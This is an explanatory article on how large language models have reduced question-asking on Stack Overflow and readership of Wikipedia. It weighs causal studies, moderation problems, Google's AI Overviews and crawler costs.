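# Large language models and the decline of Stack Overflow and other digital public goods

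## How shared knowledge sites work and why AI might undermine them

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask technical questions and other programmers answer them without pay. Joel Spolsky and Jeff Atwood launched it in September 2008. It belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of sites that use the same format for other subjects, such as mathematics. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that programmers had written about 58 million questions and answers on Stack Overflow by June 2023.

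Many programmers now ask their questions to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. New questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 109,000 in November 2022, the month OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, to fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. Because the models were trained partly on Stack Overflow, several researchers have argued that AI is displacing the people whose freely shared work it draws on, and that Wikipedia and other volunteer sites face the same risk.

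### Questions, votes and an archive

A user posts a question and adds up to five tags, such as the name of a programming language. Other users write answers, often several per question. Registered users vote posts up or down, so the most useful answers rise to the top of the page. The asker can put a green checkmark on the answer that solved the problem.

Votes also feed a score called reputation. Spolsky described the original rules in *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), on his blog Joel on Software. An upvote on an answer earned its writer 10 points. A downvote took 2 points from the writer and 1 from the voter, so that nobody would downvote lightly. In *What is reputation?*, a help page for the private version of its software, Stack Overflow calls reputation a rough measurement of how much the community trusts a user, and says that users with the highest scores get many of the moderators'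 tools.

Stack Overflow co-founder Joel Spolsky described the goal as a permanent, useful artifact for the millions of people who have questions but never open an account, according to notes on his talk in Business of Software's *Joel Spolsky* (2012). During the trial period in August 2008, he himself went to ask a programming question and found that someone had already asked it, as he wrote in Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008). The search function found good answers before he could post, so this kind of success doesn't show up in a count of posts.

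Longtime contributor Jon Skeet wrote in *Stack Overflow Culture* (2018) that askers want to get past their problem quickly, while answerers want each post to have lasting value for the site. In his invented example, a programmer complains that a random-number generator keeps giving the same numbers and asks whether it is broken. Skeet suspects that the code creates several generators in such quick succession that they all take the same starting value from the system clock and produce the same sequence. He would still want to see the code, and if it confirmed his guess, he would close the question as a duplicate and point to the existing answer. The asker, who only wanted the fix, may feel that the effort of writing a better question was wasted.

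Now suppose nobody has asked this before and the asker does supply the code. A volunteer explains the clock problem and suggests creating one generator and reusing it, which fixes the program. The volunteer earns some points and has a public example of a clear explanation. Anyone who searches the web for the same symptom can then find the page, perhaps for years, and someone may add a better answer when the language changes. A company that trains an LLM on the page also benefits.

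### Why people answer without pay

Spolsky was surprised that printing a number beside someone's name would motivate anybody. He explained that people like to know they have made a difference, and an upvote shows writers that their effort helped someone. He thought points could encourage people who were already interested, but could not make anyone do something they didn't want to do. Skeet is also motivated by teaching, and hopes that askers will get better at diagnosing their own problems.

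Some of the reward for contributing is professional. Stack Overflow once planned a recruiting service in which programmers' CVs linked to their accounts on the site. In *Programmer search engine*, published on Joel on Software, Spolsky argued that a hiring manager learns more from a detailed answer on an obscure programming topic than from a school club. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite later research finding that contributors use their record on the site to signal ability to employers.

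Most of these motives depend on an audience. An upvote requires a reader, and a reputation is less useful on a site that employers have stopped looking at. Answers also depend on questions. In Joel on Software's *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams*, Spolsky contrasted the Q&A format with wikis, where people write documentation in the hope that it might help someone one day. An answer on a Q&A site helps a particular person right away. A fall in questions would therefore probably reduce the number of answers, even if every expert stayed willing to write them.

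Shared knowledge sites also need newcomers, because regular contributors eventually leave and others have to replace them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite earlier research to support the view that a steady flow of new users keeps such sites relevant in the long run. Stack Overflow had trouble attracting newcomers well before ChatGPT. Spolsky conceded in 2018 that a downvote "feels like a slap in the face", that many people had probably stayed away as a result, and that the scoring disproportionately put off programmers from underrepresented groups. Any estimate of AI's effect has to separate it from this older problem.

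### A commons that reading does not wear out

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that Stack Overflow meets both conditions, since reading it does not diminish it and anyone with an internet connection can read it. Free online resources like this are called digital public goods. The related term "knowledge commons" refers to the body of openly readable knowledge that a community produces and maintains together, with an emphasis on the maintenance.

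Stack Overflow cannot be used up like a common pasture, where each herder gains by adding another animal until the grass is gone. A million people can read the answer about random numbers, and it will still be intact for the next reader. Training an LLM on the page does not use it up either.

The supply of new contributions can run short. Programming languages change, new software libraries appear and old answers go out of date, so an archive that nobody adds to slowly loses value even if every page is still there. In *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham (2026) borrow a term from ecology to say that visits to a site help regenerate its stock of volunteer energy. On this view, the danger is that people stay away, which is nearly the opposite of overgrazing.

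### The paradox of reuse

This worry predates chatbots. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, raised it in *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines* (2015), the opening talk of a workshop in Oxford. Google had begun to answer some searches directly on its results page, in panels that often used text from Wikipedia. People who found what they needed in a panel had no reason to visit the site that supplied it. Taraborelli called this the paradox of reuse. Others spoke of a "death spiral", in which fewer visitors would mean fewer editors and donations, then worse articles, and eventually worse material for Google too.

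McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) tested the first step of that spiral in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*. They wrote a browser extension that silently removed Wikipedia material from Google's results, and asked 224 people recruited online to look up the answers to several questions. For results pages that originally had both a Wikipedia link and a panel with Wikipedia content, participants went on to Wikipedia after 11.1% of searches when they could see the panel and 20.5% when the extension had removed it. The panels also made people more likely to say they had found the information on Google (52% with panels, 9% without).

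The same researchers ran a smaller study in which 22 people used the extension on their own computers for two to three weeks. It logged too few suitable searches to settle the question about panels, but it showed how much Google and Wikipedia relied on each other. Of 298 visits to Wikipedia, 84.5% came through Google. When the extension hid Wikipedia's links, the share of results pages on which people clicked anything fell from 26.1% to 14.0%, although this difference was only marginally significant after accounting for differences between participants.

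These fairly small studies covered only desktop computers and measured visits over minutes or weeks. They could not show whether fewer visits lead to fewer edits, so the rest of the spiral remained a hypothesis. McMahon and colleagues thought it unlikely that the most active editors, who write most of Wikipedia, reach most of the pages they edit through Google, though a search may have first brought them to the site.

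### What chatbots change

Nick Vincent, whose doctoral research grew out of this work, applied the paradox to ChatGPT soon after its release. In *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition* (2022), he expected a more extreme form of it because users would see fewer links than on a search page, and the answers would draw on Stack Exchange, Reddit and academic papers as well as Wikipedia. He gave the example of 100 people who search for the answer to a programming question, one of whom becomes a contributor. A chatbot that serves all 100 could reduce the number of new contributors to zero. The true ratio may be much lower, since Vincent also quotes a rough estimate from 2011 that 99.98% of readers never edit, and a site would then need even more readers to gain each contributor.

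Links have since partly returned, because chatbots now often search the web and cite what they find. Vincent and Pham distinguish the reuse of a site's content without credit from the more general competition for people's attention. A prominent link can supply the missing credit, but it helps much less with the competition for attention, because a person who already has a good answer has little reason to click.

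For Stack Overflow, the more important change seems to be that questions become private. A panel on Google could save someone a visit, but a programmer whose problem no page covered still had to ask in public. Now that programmer can ask a chatbot. For the earlier random-number question, the chatbot gives a diagnosis fitted to the programmer's own code in seconds, and nobody demands a clearer write-up or closes the question as a duplicate. This is probably a better service for the asker. But no volunteer earns points or recognition, and because the exchange doesn't produce a public page, the next programmer with the same bug has to ask again.

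The company that runs the chatbot may keep the exchange, including any message about whether the fix worked. In an early version of *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) wrote that conversations with ChatGPT were OpenAI's exclusive property and that only OpenAI could learn from them. That is somewhat too strong for today's AI tools, since some users have copies of their own transcripts and can refuse to let a company train on them. Even so, an exchange becomes public only if someone takes the extra step of publishing it.

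The public loses little with this bug, because the explanation is already in the archive. It would lose more if the question were about a library that came out last month and the chatbot helped the programmer find a fix that nobody had written down.

### The argument as a chain of claims

The case that AI undermines shared knowledge sites is really several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

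1. LLMs learn from what people contribute to public sites.
2. People then use the models in place of the site, which is called substitution.
3. With fewer questions and fewer readers, contributors have weaker reasons to write.
4. The community stops renewing the commons, and the archive goes stale.
5. Later models suffer for lack of fresh human material, and the public loses a shared resource.

Few people dispute that models learn from public sites. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that OpenAI made partnership agreements with both Stack Overflow and Reddit in 2024, which suggests that AI developers still valued the data. They argue for nearly the whole chain, but they measured only posting activity and inferred the harm to future models from it.

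Several steps in this chain might not occur. If the questions that disappear are mostly duplicates that Skeet would have closed anyway, contributors may not miss them. If a subject changes slowly, an old archive can stay useful for a long time.

The last claim is the least secure, partly because it combines two different losses. Vincent and Pham note that models keep getting better even though the public sites are in trouble, but they warn against concluding that public data never mattered. Their explanation is that much of the effort that once went into public sites now goes into private collections of data. Most visitors to Stack Overflow only read, while nearly every user of a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code for the user) produces a record of a problem and an attempt to solve it. A company that trains on such records might keep improving its models even when few people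 still post on the public site. In that case, the first four claims would all be true, but the models would not get worse.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expected models to get worse, in part because of evidence for model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. But they also saw that private records give a company with many users an advantage, because it can learn from their conversations while a new competitor must rely on a shrinking supply of open data.

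It is harder to tell whether the public has gained or lost. Vincent and Pham describe today's AI services as subsidized club goods. Like a public good, a club good can serve many people at once, but its owner can shut people out. They accept that the present arrangement may well be more useful to more people than the old one, and they doubt that most users would choose a raw copy of Stack Exchange's data over an account with a coding agent. But they worry that the benefit lasts only as long as the owner is willing to provide it cheaply. They imagine a company that ends its $200-a-month plan and sells only $100,000 packages to managers who want to replace their workers. Nobody could restrict access to the old Stack Overflow answers in this way, because anyone could download a copy and keep it.

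## How much of Stack Overflow's decline AI caused, and who left

Anyone can count the questions on Stack Overflow with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German website for IT professionals, gives these monthly totals:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the highest month) | 207,169 |
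| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count for October 2026 had reached 808 by October 24, so the month probably ended near 1,000. August's total was 1,019, so the fall seems to have slowed, at least for now.

The exact totals depend on when someone runs the query. The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, and older months have had more time to lose questions this way, so the true fall since 2014 is probably somewhat steeper than the table shows. For December 2024, *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives an earlier count of 25,566, over 40% more than the figure above. Deletions could explain this drop, but some totals have grown. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported 3,314 questions for December 2025 from a query in August 2026, and KIberblick's later figure is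 4,166. Neither outlet explains the increase. These discrepancies affect comparisons between recent months, but they are far too small to change the overall trend.

Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell by almost half in the nearly nine years before ChatGPT and by 99% in the nearly four years after it. In absolute terms, the two drops are about the same size, at 98,000 and 108,000 questions per month. The same data can therefore be used to blame either AI or the site itself.

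### Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites

Some of the decline in questions after November 2022 would have happened without ChatGPT. To estimate how much ChatGPT caused, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. They counted weekly posts (questions and answers) from January 2022 to the end of May 2023.

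The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four Q&A sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow cover university-level and research-level mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault cover programming, but ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, so people there needed a workaround to reach it.

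The researchers then fitted this equation:

log(posts) = platform effect + week effect + β × treated + error

The platform effect accounts for Stack Overflow being far larger than the other sites. The week effect accounts for anything that affected all five sites at once, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much further Stack Overflow fell than the comparison platforms did.

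Suppose, using invented numbers, that Stack Overflow fell from 1,000 posts a week to 765 while a comparison platform fell from 100 to 90. The comparison platform lost 10%, so without ChatGPT Stack Overflow would presumably have fallen to 900. Its actual 765 posts are 15% below that. Because the equation uses logarithms, this 15% gap appears as β = log(765/900), or about −0.163.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same β in the real data. Since 1 − e^(−0.163) is about 0.15, posting on Stack Overflow was on average 15% lower than expected from the comparison platforms. This average covers the whole period after ChatGPT's release, including the first weeks, when few programmers had started using it. When the researchers estimated the effect separately for each week, they found a steady decline beginning about eight weeks after the release. It leveled off at around 25% by the end of April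 2023, about when traffic to ChatGPT peaked. The 25% in the paper's abstract is therefore the gap near the end of the period.

Even the 15% estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 24%. The evidence is weaker for questions alone, which the monthly counts measure. Questions fell by about 10% relative to the comparison platforms, a result that was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

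### What kind of posts disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT had absorbed only duplicates and careless questions by looking at each post's votes five weeks after it appeared. If bad questions had moved to ChatGPT, the share of questions with a negative score should have fallen, but it stayed flat. The share with a positive score rose slightly for a while, mostly as the share with a score of zero fell. Answer scores did not change. The researchers also cite an estimate that duplicates make up only about 3% of posts, too few to account for the decline in posts.

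Votes are a rough measure of quality and might not reveal a shift toward harder problems. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites Gallea's finding that questions posted after ChatGPT's release were more complex and better documented. Both findings could be true if the site lost many good but routine questions, which readers would have voted up as readily as the difficult ones that remained.

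The pattern across programming languages fits the AI explanation well. The researchers compared 69 languages and related technologies on Stack Overflow and found that the decline steepened for most of them. Python and JavaScript were among the most affected. Languages with more projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, tended to have larger declines (correlation −0.45). ChatGPT had the most material to learn from on these languages. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards, rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Programmers use CUDA for machine learning, so the AI boom may have led to new questions about it.

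This part of the study compared each language with its own earlier trend, because other sites use different tags and couldn't serve as comparisons. Popular languages also differ from niche ones in other ways, such as how many answered questions they already had on the site. But answered questions accumulate slowly, so it is hard to see why they would cause a break in the trend in December 2022.

### How far to trust the estimate

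Stack Overflow is the only affected site in the comparison, so the estimate of ChatGPT's effect would include the effect of anything else that happened to Stack Overflow alone that winter. More weeks of data would not solve this problem. Stack Overflow's own survey from May 2023 gives some independent support for an effect of ChatGPT. Among the 89,184 developers who responded, ChatGPT users were slightly less likely, by 0.8 percentage points, to contribute every week than otherwise similar non-users. The true difference may be larger, because people who had already left the site were less likely to take the survey, but the survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the difference.

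The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow and the other sites would have changed at the same rate. This assumption is important because Stack Overflow was already in decline. Its weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year and stood at about 60,000 in 2022. If the comparison platforms had been stable, that older decline alone could have produced roughly half of the 15%. The researchers report that the sites moved in similar ways before the release, and that their result held when they let each platform follow its own trend and also when they extended the data back to 2019.

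The raw numbers make it unlikely that the older decline explains everything. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, which is nearly three years' worth of the earlier decline. (The paper says more than five years' worth, but that does not match its own figure of 7,000 a year.)

People in Russia and China could get around the restrictions on ChatGPT, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not observe how many did. They got similar results without the Russian and Chinese sites. Any use of ChatGPT by people on the comparison platforms would have reduced posting there too and made the gap look smaller than the true effect, so they call 25% a lower bound. That seems right for this problem, but the estimate could still be too high if the parallel-trends assumption is wrong.

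The study also does not extend the comparison beyond May 2023, because by then better models had become available in Russia and China and chatbots had improved at mathematics. The four comparison sites therefore no longer showed what a site without AI would look like. Most of the collapse came later. According to PPC Land's yearly totals, Stack Overflow still received an average of about 66,000 questions a month in 2023. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT sped up the decline in the six months after its release, but it does not estimate how much of the fall to 969 questions AI caused.

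### Strict moderation and the older decline

Many programmers think Stack Overflow drove users away by closing questions quickly and discouraging newcomers, a problem Spolsky conceded in 2018. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Slashdot's *How Stack Overflow's Reputation System Led To Its Own Downfall* summarizes an InfoWorld article that blames the reputation system for a decline that began in 2014. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* notes that from about 2020 programmers also joined Discord and Telegram groups, where it was easier to ask a question without being reprimanded.

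Questions on Stack Overflow were declining before ChatGPT's release. The site received more than two million a year from 2013 through 2017, then 1.76 million in 2019 and 1.34 million in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it can have had almost no effect on these totals.

From March 2014 to November 2022, monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell by an average of about 7% a year. If that rate had continued, the site would have received roughly 82,000 questions in September 2026. The decline was faster just before ChatGPT, at about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, perhaps partly because a surge during the pandemic had ended. At that rate, the site would have received roughly 58,000 questions in September 2026, compared with the 969 it actually received.

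The projection is crude, but moderation would have had to become dramatically worse right after ChatGPT's release to explain that gap, and its critics mostly describe a problem that was already many years old. Some developers also blame AI rather than moderation. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance programmer who used to visit the site ten times a day, thinks AI killed it. He told ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) that people had always complained about moderation and "kept using the site anyway". The company accepts that AI changed habits. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), one of its executives writes that 64% of respondents to the 2026 developer survey visit less often for simple questions.

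The two causes probably also strengthened each other. A programmer who expects to have a question closed has more reason to try a chatbot, and a friendlier site might have kept more of its users. Once enough people leave, the remaining askers wait longer for answers, which gives them another reason to go elsewhere. It may therefore be impossible to divide the blame precisely. Without AI, Stack Overflow would probably have kept tens of thousands of monthly questions but continued to shrink.

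### Reddit and the disagreement about newcomers

A separate team reached a similar estimate for the first months using a different method. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied Stack Overflow and developer communities on Reddit. An early version, Burtch et al. (2023), compared the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report its estimate as a fall in posting of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

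Comparing Stack Overflow with its own previous year accounts for seasonal patterns, but it cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else new that winter. Comparing it with other sites over the same weeks can help with that problem, though those sites may have trends of their own. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their rough agreement makes both estimates more believable.

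Burtch and colleagues found no evidence of decline in Reddit's programming communities, so a general slump in programming is not a good explanation for Stack Overflow's decline. Programmers on Reddit had the same access to ChatGPT, and the researchers suggest that social ties protected their communities. This is plausible, but Reddit also hosts opinions, news and career advice, which a chatbot could not replace as easily as the answer to a coding error. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, and the data stop in March 2023.

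The two teams disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from newer users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost the reverse when they sorted posts by how often the author had posted before. Relative to the comparison platforms, posts by first-time users fell by 8%, and posts by experts, who had more than 100 earlier posts, fell by 15%. The largest fall was 22%, both for people with 1 to 10 earlier posts and for those with 11 to 100.

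The studies' results may differ partly because of the comparisons used. If first-time posting was falling on many Q&A sites at once, newcomers' posts would show a sharp drop compared with Stack Overflow's own past but little drop compared with other sites. Newcomers may also have kept arriving but not returned after their first post. That would reduce the number of posts by people with some experience, the group in which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a large fall.

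Some newer evidence for this second possibility comes from elsewhere in the Stack Exchange network. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven of the network's communities by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. After ChatGPT's release, newcomers to the communities whose questions AI handles best became nearly 50% less likely to stay for a year, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed. If Stack Overflow followed the same pattern, it was losing newcomers who would have become experts before many of its current experts left.

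### Did the experts leave too?

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland's business school thinks experts have their own reason to leave. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports on his working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*, which follows 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Low-reputation users had always tended to leave sooner, but after generative AI became widely available, high-reputation users began to leave at an increasing rate and steadily closed the gap.

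Ching explains this with what he calls signal compression. When a chatbot can help anyone write an answer that looks expert, a real expert's answer no longer stands out, so the expert gets less recognition for writing it. *When Generative AI Devalues Quantity Signals* (Ru, Tang and Wang, 2026) also found that highly skilled users of programming platforms participated less, which it attributes to their wanting to avoid the noise.

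Records of who left cannot show why they left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and expert users cut back more on answers than on questions, and they offer a simpler explanation, that the audience for answers had shrunk. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart, because the topics where chatbots imitate experts best are probably also the topics where questions disappeared fastest.

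Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped users by what they did on the site rather than by reputation. Among everyone who posted in the year before ChatGPT's release, they classed those with at least ten posts as "consumers" if 80% or more of their posts were questions, and as "producers" if 80% or more were answers. Consumers made up only 1.2% of users and producers 2.2%, since about 95% had posted fewer than ten times.

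After the release, consumers asked fewer questions and wrote more answers on average, while producers wrote fewer answers and asked about as many questions as before. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI helped some consumers write answers they could not have written alone. To test this, they had an OpenAI model answer about 54,600 of the site's questions and measured how closely people's answers resembled the model's. The resemblance increased for consumers and barely changed for producers. Askers became less likely to accept consumers' answers, with an immediate drop of about 2 percentage points, and more likely to accept producers' answers.

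Consumers' average number of answers rose largely because those who stopped answering had written fewer answers than those who continued. Of the consumers who had written answers before the release, 4,506 stopped and 2,802 continued at almost exactly the same rate. Only 611 consumers began to answer for the first time, so the number who answered at all fell by more than half.

Another problem is that Kim and colleagues grouped people by their behavior in the year before ChatGPT's release. Someone who mostly asked questions one year will often have a more ordinary mix the next, and someone who mostly answered will often answer less. So the averages would probably have moved in the reported directions even without ChatGPT. They got similar results with other cutoffs, but that does not remove the problem if those cutoffs still use the same year. The study also had no comparison platform, and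 its groups exclude everyone who first posted after the release.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that producers increasingly asked about new topics. In the year after ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of producers' questions had a tag that had never appeared on the site before the release, compared with 1.9% of consumers' questions. This shows a difference between the two groups but not a change over time, because none of these tags existed before ChatGPT. Producers may always have asked more about the newest tools.

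## Wikipedia's readers, editors and costs

Wikipedia depends on its readers less directly than Stack Overflow does. Editors can write articles without readers' questions, so they can keep working when readers switch to chatbots. But Wikipedia's new editors and donors come from its readers, so chatbots could still start the "death spiral" that people once feared from Google's panels. AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy pages in bulk) also add to the site's costs by using its servers.

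The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 estimates that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month. It counts about 7.7 million donors, or 0.51% of readers, and 273,000 editors, or 0.02%. If editors were a fixed share of readers, losing 8% of readers would mean about 22,000 fewer editors. But a fall in reading doesn't prove a fall in editing or donations. The loss of editors could be much smaller, since AI can easily answer people who only want to check a date, and they were probably never going to edit. Some editors are also recruited directly. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) credits the organization's own recruitment programs with about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia.

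### The first year of ChatGPT

The early evidence showed no general decline. In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) tracked page views, visitors, edits and editors in twelve languages from January 2021 to January 2024. ChatGPT was available in the main countries where six of the languages are spoken, including English and Arabic. The other six, including Farsi and Vietnamese, are spoken mostly in countries where it was unavailable for all or most of that time. They estimated how much each measure changed after ChatGPT's release, allowing for seasonal patterns and longer trends.

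The number of editors did not change significantly in seven of the twelve languages, including English. It rose in four and fell only in Uzbek, one of the languages without access to ChatGPT. Page views rose in ten languages. The increases tended to be larger where ChatGPT was unavailable (30% in Farsi, for example, against about 7.5% in English), so Reeves and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth where it was available. This is weak evidence, because anything else that drew Iranians to Wikipedia that year would also have widened the gap.

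### Articles that ChatGPT could imitate

A site's total can hide losses on some articles if others are growing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared articles that ChatGPT could imitate well with articles it could not.

The researchers took the 1,000 most-viewed English articles of each month from July 2015 to November 2023 and kept the 2,206 created since January 2020. They gave each title to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and asked it to write an encyclopedia article. Another OpenAI model converted each real article and its imitation into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers scored each pair by cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. They called articles above the median score "similar"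 and the rest "dissimilar".

They then used difference-in-differences to compare the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. Among articles up to six months old, similar articles each had about 29,000 fewer monthly views than the change in dissimilar articles would predict. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15,500 to 42,500. Similar articles also received about 7 fewer edits a month, though this was significant only at the 10% level. For articles older than ten months, the effect on views remained, but the effect on edits was close to zero. The paper does not give average views or edits for these articles, so the results can't be converted to percentages.

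These falls are relative to dissimilar articles. In the paper's charts, activity on similar articles barely changed after the release, while activity on dissimilar articles rose. ChatGPT may have held back growth in activity on similar articles, or something else may have raised interest in the dissimilar ones.

The similarity score is also hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and editors created nearly all of the articles in the six-month comparison after that. A high score may therefore mean that the training data covered an older subject that had only just received an article, or that the model could predict the contents from the title. Articles about new events would probably score lower, and they may gain and lose readers differently.

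### The fall that bots had hidden

In October 2025, the Foundation reported that human pageviews, those left after it removes automated traffic, were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* reports that Wikipedia seemed to gain many readers in Brazil in May 2025, but these were bots designed to look human. The Foundation then improved its bot detection and recounted, and found that human traffic had fallen when it had seemed steady.

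The chart that Computing reproduces shows revised counts only from April 2025 onward. If the 2024 figures still include bots that the old rules missed, the true fall was somewhat smaller than 8%.

The Foundation now calls the decline in traffic from Google structural, and says that nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google. It seems to expect further losses, since one of its targets is to keep the drop in page views from Google under 10% through the end of December 2026 (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

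Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, looked at which subjects lost readers. He sampled 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 articles that editors have listed as vital, and compared their page views in the year to March 2026 with those in 2016–2019. Views fell 26% across eight major languages and 15% in English. Mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85%, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages.

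The pattern by subject fits the AI explanation, since a chatbot can explain a theorem well, and people often look up a person because of something in the news. The pattern by language fits less well, because English held up best even though its speakers have been heavy users of chatbots. Villa thinks LLMs are probably the biggest cause, but he doesn't try to separate their effect from those of social media, apps and changes at Google.

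He also found that recently edited articles kept more of their readers. On English Wikipedia, the most recently edited tenth of articles lost about 7% of its views and the least recently edited tenth lost 34%. Good maintenance may attract readers, but editors also tend to update the articles that people are already reading.

### Google's AI summaries

The best causal evidence concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 and brought them to the European Union in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and about 530,000 with their French versions.

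In the German comparison, monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article, or 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%. If visits to the English articles had fallen at the German rate, each article would have received about 3,764 a month. The actual figure was 5.45% lower. The comparison with French gave a shortfall of 4.82%. Together, the estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month. But if German is a good guide, more than two-thirds of the fall in English visits would have happened anyway.

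Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google shows a summary for only some searches, so the effect on searches that do show one must be larger than the overall effect. PPC Land reports that in a randomized experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen with 1,065 Chrome users, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared. The two findings are compatible, because UCLA Anderson Review reports that AI Overviews appear on about a fifth of results pages, and a 40% loss on a fifth of searches would be roughly 8% overall.

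The Wikipedia estimate depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that their result holds if any unrelated divergence after the launch was at most 40% as large as the biggest one before it (35% for French). That margin is not wide, and they had only five months of earlier data, too few to show whether English traffic normally falls behind in summer and fall. A comparison with Japanese gave a much larger drop of 16.5%, which supports the direction of the effect but makes its size less certain. Southern (2026) notes in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

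### A wider change in habits

The Foundation blames both AI and social media for the loss of readers. Christophe Henner, a former chair of its board, gives AI a smaller role. He writes that "AI is an accelerant, not the fire" in *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay republished in January by The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. He thinks younger people scroll through fragments instead of searching for articles, and that the encyclopedia itself may be losing its appeal.

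Some of the timing supports him. In his figures, page views across the Foundation's projects were at 94% of their 2016 level in 2022, recovered to 98% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and fell to 91% in 2025. ChatGPT came out too late to explain the dip in 2022. German search visits also fell without AI Overviews, but Germans could use ChatGPT, so AI may still have caused part of that fall.

Henner's main comparison, between a 9% fall in page views and an 83% rise in internet users since 2016, is less persuasive. One reader replied that much of the growth in users could be in places where Wikipedia was never widely available, such as China, which blocks it. Henner's figures also don't separate readers by age, so his explanation about young people remains a plausible guess.

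### New accounts and active editors

According to Henner, new registrations across the Foundation's projects fell 10% between 2016 and 2021, from 317,000 a month to 286,000, and another 29% by 2025, to 202,000. Page views fell only about 8% between 2021 and 2025, so the loss of readers probably doesn't explain most of the fall in registrations.

Editing has held steady, at 21.6 million edits a month in 2021 and 21.4 million in 2025. Henner concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work. Readers questioned this, and one pointed out that if the totals include Wikidata, the Foundation's database of facts, they may largely reflect semi-automated tools that split one change into many edits. Readers also complained that Henner had used an AI model to help write the essay and produce its charts.

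The Signpost (2026) reported in June that English Wikipedia had reached a milestone in its number of highly active editors, which suggests that its core group is not shrinking. But according to the Foundation's draft plan, the most active administrators and other users with special permissions are not being replaced fast enough.

### Crawlers and paid access

Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion automated views of Wikipedia in 2025. Human views averaged about 508 million a day over the past decade, or 185 billion a year, so there is roughly one automated view for every two human ones. Crawlers can cost more to serve than people do because they request obscure pages and images that the servers do not keep ready for quick delivery.

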